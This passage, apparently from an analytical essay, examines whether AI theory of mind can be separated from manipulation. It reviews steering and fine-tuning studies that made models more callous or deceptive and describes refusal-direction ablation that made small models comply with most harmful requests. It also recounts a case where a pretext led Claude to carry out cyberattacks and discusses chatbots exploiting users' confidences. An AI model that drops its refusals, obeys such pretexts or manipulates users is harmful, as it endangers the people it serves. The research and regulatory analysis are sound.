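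Berg and Lulla found three more features by searching the labels for words such as "narcissistic". Strengthening these features raised the model's rating of its own callousness by 1.23 points but left its answers about everyday situations almost unchanged, at 1.33. If callousness ratings can change while choices stay almost the same, cognitive empathy ratings could also stay the same while the ability gets worse. A better test would give the steered model questions with right answers, such as whether Mary knows about the mould in her can of Pringles.

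Even if the ratings are accurate, cognitive empathy was not independent of the steering. It fell at half strength, fell further at full strength and rose when the researchers steered the opposite way. Berg and Lulla call the fall modest and stress how large the effect on the everyday situations was, using a measure called Cohen's d:

d = difference between the averages / typical spread of the scores

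For the everyday situations, the difference was 0.77 and the spread between runs was about 0.07, which gives an effect size (d) of 10.6. In research on people, a d of 0.8 counts as large because people differ a great deal from one another. Five runs of the same model differ so little that even a small change produces a very large d. The fall in cognitive empathy has a d of about 10. The change in points gives a better comparison, and by that measure callousness changed nearly five times as much as cognitive empathy.

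The answers about everyday situations are also limited evidence of behaviour, because they are only self-reports of what the model would do. The prompt described the task as a personality questionnaire and required a single-digit answer.

Some changes may not be specific to the dark features. On dilemmas where the harm has no good justification, the model endorsed harm 20% of the time before steering and 48% with the dark features. But it also rose to 46% with the features from the label search, and to 40% with steering in the opposite direction, which should have made the model kinder. Almost any steering may make the model's moral judgements worse. A comparison with randomly chosen features would help to settle this, but Berg and Lulla don't report one.

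Steering the opposite way also raised the model's narcissism score and slightly raised its callousness. A developer therefore couldn't make this model kinder just by turning the same features down.

Berg and Lulla also argue that the three features encode separate parts of an antisocial disposition. This has some support, since "acting without consequences" made the model more willing to ignore bullying, while "manipulation and control" affected exploitation but not callousness or aggression. Averaged over the everyday situations, the features' separate effects add up to 0.85 points, and their combined effect was 0.77. At least for this average, the figures contradict Berg and Lulla's claim that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects, which they take as evidence that the features reinforce one another.

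### Whether deception stayed the same

The lying task gives the model two options and the amounts that it and another player would each gain from them. The model sends a message saying which option is better for the other player, who trusts it. Its answers were the same in every condition, even when the prompt described it as a deeply Machiavellian person who manipulates others for personal gain. If the task measured willingness to lie, that prompt should have had some effect.

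When the researchers swapped the payoffs of the two options as a check, the model still recommended B. Its choice therefore seems to have depended on the option's label rather than on who would gain, so the task is a poor test of its honesty.

The two questions about deception are more useful. They asked about letting a colleague take the blame for something and about hiding a car's defect from a buyer, and the model gave both the lowest possible score with and without steering. Steering may still have had a small effect, because the tendency to deceive could grow without becoming strong enough to move the answer from 1 to 2. The Machiavellian prompt did raise both scores. Under that prompt, the average over all twelve situations was 4.83, or 58 points out of 60, so neither deception answer can have been below 3. Steering raised neither, which is evidence of a difference, though it comes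 from only two questions.

Other answers suggest that steering did make the model more deceptive. It became more willing to let a misunderstanding continue when the model benefited (from 2.00 to 3.60), which Berg and Lulla classify as exploitation. In one of the moral dilemmas, it also became willing to hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. Both actions leave someone with a false belief for the model's own benefit, and most people would call them deceptive. The finding that deception did not change therefore depends partly on which questions count as deception.

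### Training models on questionnaire answers

An earlier study with a similar lying task, *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, March 2026), did find more lying. The researchers fine-tuned seven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the same Llama model, on sets of 36 to about 140 examples. Each example paired a statement from a Dark Triad questionnaire with the darkest possible answer, such as "I strongly agree".

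The models trained on all three traits told an average of 1.44 lies in three opportunities, compared with 1.03 for the original models. They also endorsed unjustified harm in 44.3% of dilemmas, up from 22.3%. Cognitive empathy did not fall, averaging 3.62 in the original models, 3.63 in those trained on Machiavellianism, 3.84 in those trained on psychopathy and 4.16 in those trained on narcissism. The models trained on Machiavellianism scored 2.39, down from 4.64, on a scale where a low score means taking pleasure in other people's suffering.

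These results agree with Berg and Lulla's on empathy but not on deception. The difference could come from the method, because fine-tuning can change the whole model, whereas the steering strengthened three features. The training data may also matter, because one of the Machiavellianism questionnaires has questions directly about honesty and lying, so a model that learned the dark answers learned to approve of lying.

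Random answers may explain part of the increase in lying, because Lulla and colleagues report that the training made their models worse at following instructions. A model that answered at random would average 1.5 lies in three opportunities and 1.5 honest answers in the three rounds that tested honesty. The models trained on narcissism came fairly close, with 1.62 lies and 1.81 honest answers. But random answers, which would produce 50% endorsement, can't explain the results on dilemmas where the harm serves a greater good. Endorsement there rose from 49.6% to 71.9% in the models trained on all three traits.

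Lulla and colleagues also trained models on the opposite answers, which lowered their average Dark Triad score from 2.73 to 1.89. Fine-tuning could therefore raise or lower the models' self-reported scores, which steering did not do reliably.

Both studies suggest that a model's disposition can change a great deal while its reported understanding of people hardly changes. But both measured that understanding with the same questionnaire, so neither shows that the ability itself remained. Williams's experiments are better evidence in one respect, because a single model used its notes about users to help some and exploit others.

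### Removing refusals

In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (March 2026), Kim, Street and colleagues tested theory of mind in Llama-3-8B and two Gemma 2 models after partly disabling their safety training. All three are small open models from 2024. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether training a model not to claim to be conscious also damages its theory of mind.

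They used the fact that refusing a harmful request depends largely on a single direction in these models' activations. To find it, they subtracted the average activation for 260 harmless instructions from the average for 260 harmful ones. They then removed that direction r, scaled to length 1, from every activation x:

new x = x − (x·r)r

For example, if x is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), the new x is (0, 4), which removes the part of x along r and leaves the rest unchanged. After this change, the models complied with more than three quarters of a set of harmful requests, up from at most 8%.

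The researchers then compared theory-of-mind scores before and after. MoToMQA asks about beliefs within beliefs, up to six levels deep. HI-ToM asks where characters think an object is after others have moved it or misled them about it. SimpleToM includes the story about the mouldy Pringles. The last column gives results from a follow-up in July 2026, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, which used the same three models. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

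| Test | March, with step-by-step reasoning | March, without it | July, with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoToMQA | +2.4 | −3.3 | −1.4 |
| HI-ToM | −4.2 | +2.0 | +0.2 |
| SimpleToM | +0.8 | +0.3 | not tested |

None of these changes is statistically significant, and those on MoToMQA and HI-ToM include both gains and losses, as chance would produce. But the March tests could have missed a moderate effect. With step-by-step reasoning, the true change on HI-ToM could be anything from a fall of about nine points to a gain of about one. The SimpleToM results are more precise and make a change of more than about four points unlikely.

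The researchers also compared the refusal direction inside Llama-3-8B with the direction that separates right from wrong answers about people's mental states. Fine-tuning barely changed their average cosine similarity (a difference of 0.001). It did lower the refusal direction's similarity to the direction for attributing minds to things such as robots, animals and the ocean (a difference of −0.167). This fits the test results, though two abilities can affect each other even when their directions are unrelated.

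Safety training therefore doesn't have to make a model worse at understanding people, though it may have done so in the past. According to the July paper, all the models the team first examined did worse on theory-of-mind tasks when their claims to be conscious were suppressed, but this changed as developers released new versions. The paper gives no figures for this change, which suggests that it takes engineering work to suppress such claims without weakening theory of mind.

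The experiments also show that theory of mind isn't enough to make a model refuse harmful requests. The altered models understood characters about as well as before, yet they agreed to most such requests. In these models, refusals came from something other than an understanding of victims' feelings.

Neither study tested whether the altered models became more manipulative. Refusing harmful requests also gives only limited protection against manipulation. About 89% of the harmful instructions used to find the refusal direction concerned malicious use, such as making weapons, and none concerned harm within a person's relationship with an AI. A user who writes about her quarrel with Ruth isn't asking for anything harmful. To avoid the exploitative reply, the model would have to recognise the harm in its own answer or in the app owner's instruction to keep her talking.

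Removing one direction also doesn't recreate a model that never had safety training. Other things the model learned in fine-tuning, such as a gentle tone, may remain. A stronger experiment would fine-tune two copies of a model on the same data, leaving out the examples about manipulating users for one copy, then test both on theory of mind, comfort and manipulation.

### Whether theory of mind favours the defender

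Even if theory of mind cannot be separated into helpful and harmful parts, it might still do more good than harm. One argument is that it helps people and models resist manipulation more than it helps manipulators. A defender only has to recognise that somebody is hostile, and can then end the conversation or warn others. This may be easier than manipulation, which requires keeping up a deception and adapting it as the target responds. There is little direct evidence for this hypothesis so far.

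Models need better defences. *AVCORP* cites a 2025 case in which attackers told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was doing defensive testing. Claude then carried out cyberattacks for them. A model that had reasoned about what these users wanted it to believe, and why, might have treated their story as suspect.

*AVCORP* trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to ask this kind of question in a simplified version of the game Avalon. An investigator has to work out which two of the five players are evil. In each round, the investigator writes down the case for and against each player, how suspicious that player is and what the player probably believes. For strong suspects, it also notes what they seem to want others to believe. The training data came from 225 games, with dialogue written by language models.

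On 25 new games, the best version of the trained model identified exactly the right two players 18 times. Without training, the same model succeeded 6 or 12 times, depending on the prompt, and guessing would succeed about four times. Claude Opus 5.5 also succeeded 18 times, GPT-5.6 Sol 16 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro 14 times. Twenty-five games are too few to show which model is best, but the results do show that a small model trained for this task can compete with much larger ones.

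The results were weaker on 20 games between people. The trained versions were better at spotting deceivers round by round, but not consistently better at naming both deceivers at the end. The version that did best on the artificial games got 7 of the 20 right, while the untrained model got 4 or 8, depending on the prompt. Human players may give themselves away differently from language models imitating liars. Nobody has tested these detectors on deception outside the game.

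It is also unclear how much theory of mind contributed, because both kinds of detector learned to reason about players' beliefs. One also learned to label players' tactics, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of that reasoning. The training might have mostly taught the model which phrases liars use in this game.

*AVCORP* also gives a reason to doubt the defender's supposed advantage. It describes a deceiver as reasoning one level above the target. The target then has to work out how the deceiver is modelling them, and the deceiver can respond by reasoning further. If both sides get better at this together, the defender may gain nothing. The investigator in the experiment also read the dialogue after it was finished, so the liars couldn't adapt to being suspected.

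Manipulation doesn't always have to be sustained or adaptive either. A simple lie is enough to fool a trusting listener, and a manipulator who meets resistance can move on to somebody else, while the defender has to succeed every time.

False alarms are a further problem because most people are honest. Suppose that 1 in 100 users is trying to deceive a model, and that the model flags 90% of them but also 5% of honest users. Out of 10,000 users, it would flag 90 deceivers and 495 honest users, so only about 15% of its flags would be right. If it ended the conversation with everyone it flagged, it would turn away more than five honest users for every deceiver. A milder response, such as asking for evidence, would inconvenience honest users less.

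The argument also assumes that the defender's theory of mind is at least as good as the manipulator's. When a companion app manipulates its user, it uses the model's theory of mind against her. A model with a better theory of mind would help her only if it were part of a separate system that worked for her and warned her about the app.

Researchers could test whether theory of mind helps deceivers or detectors more by training them on the same theory-of-mind material. They would compare games in which neither side, one side or both sides had the training. If deceivers win less often when both sides are trained than when neither is, theory of mind helps detectors more in that game. The material could help either side. The reasoning in *AVCORP* is written only from the investigator's point of view, to avoid teaching models how to plan a deception, but the paper acknowledges that a model could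 still learn to imitate the deceptive remarks in the dialogue.

### Limits on data, memory and purpose

Developers and regulators can also restrict what a model knows about a user and what it may do with that knowledge. Suppose that Helen's brother first wrote to the chatbot in March, when he lost his job. He said he was ashamed, short of money and afraid of his father finding out. He writes again after the disastrous lunch. Different limits would protect him from different things:

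| Limit | What it could prevent | What it would cost good advice |
|---|---|---|
| Delete everything after each conversation | The app using his March confession against him months later | He has to explain everything again, and the chatbot may miss that he had asked Helen to keep the secret |
| Withhold traits such as age and health | Targeting him because he is depressed or elderly | The chatbot may miss something that should change its advice |
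| Allow memory for advice but not for advertising or keeping him on the app | A loan offer that arrives when he is most worried about money | Very little |

Deleting memory is the least selective of these measures. Clinicians have already criticised models for failing to retain what clients told them, and deletion would make this worse. Letting users choose what the chatbot remembers would reduce this problem, although someone who feels dependent on a companion app may choose to share everything with it.

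None of these limits would stop a model from exploiting what is in the current message. The exploitative reply about Ruth uses only what the user had just written, and Williams's model could tell exploitable users from others after a second exchange. Preventing a chatbot from using the current message would also prevent it from giving any advice.

Limits on data may also do little to reduce persuasion in general, because personalisation played only a modest role in Hackenburg's political experiments. They are more likely to help against manipulation that depends on knowing someone over time, such as exploiting them in the week when they are most desperate.

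Limiting the purposes for which companies may use information about a user interferes least with good advice, because it targets the harmful use directly. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already requires companies to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to reuse it in incompatible ways. A company can follow such a rule fairly easily when separate systems handle advice and advertising, by keeping conversations out of the advertising system. This is much harder when one chatbot does both, because the same activations could inform both a kind question about a user's debts and a sales pitch for a loan. An inspector would then have to judge the chatbot's replies.

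### The European ban on manipulative techniques

The EU's AI Act instead prohibits certain kinds of influence, whatever data they use. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if the technique aims to distort people's behaviour substantially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

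The condition about informed decisions distinguishes the two replies to the user quite well. The caring reply helps her decide whether to write to Ruth again, while the exploitative one hides information she needs to make that decision. Both replies require understanding her, which the law doesn't prohibit.

But the ban's condition about harm excludes many cases. Losing a friend matters a great deal, but a court might not consider it significant harm, especially if the friendship was already in trouble. Flattery that makes thousands of people slightly less willing to apologise would be even harder to bring under the ban. A chatbot that persuades a recovering addict to take methamphetamine is a much clearer case of significant harm.

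The word "purposefully" is also hard to apply to a model that learned from its users' ratings to exploit some of them, when nobody had designed it to. The ban does cover effects as well as aims, so a company can't escape it just by showing that it meant no harm.

It would also be hard to prove that a particular user would have decided differently without the suspect technique. An experiment could provide better evidence by randomly assigning users to the chatbot with or without the technique and comparing what they do. A regulator would need access to the system to run this experiment, and would have to protect participants from the harm it was investigating.

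Because the ban has demanding conditions, it should do little to restrict good advice. The Act's introductory text also says that the bans should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy, when it meets the relevant legal and medical standards. Companies that overreact to the ban could restrict good advice more. The easiest way for a company to avoid any suspicion of emotional manipulation is to have its chatbot avoid emotional subjects and refer everyone to a professional. Such a chatbot wouldn't manipulate Helen's brother, but it also wouldn't ask him whether Helen knew that his job loss was a secret.
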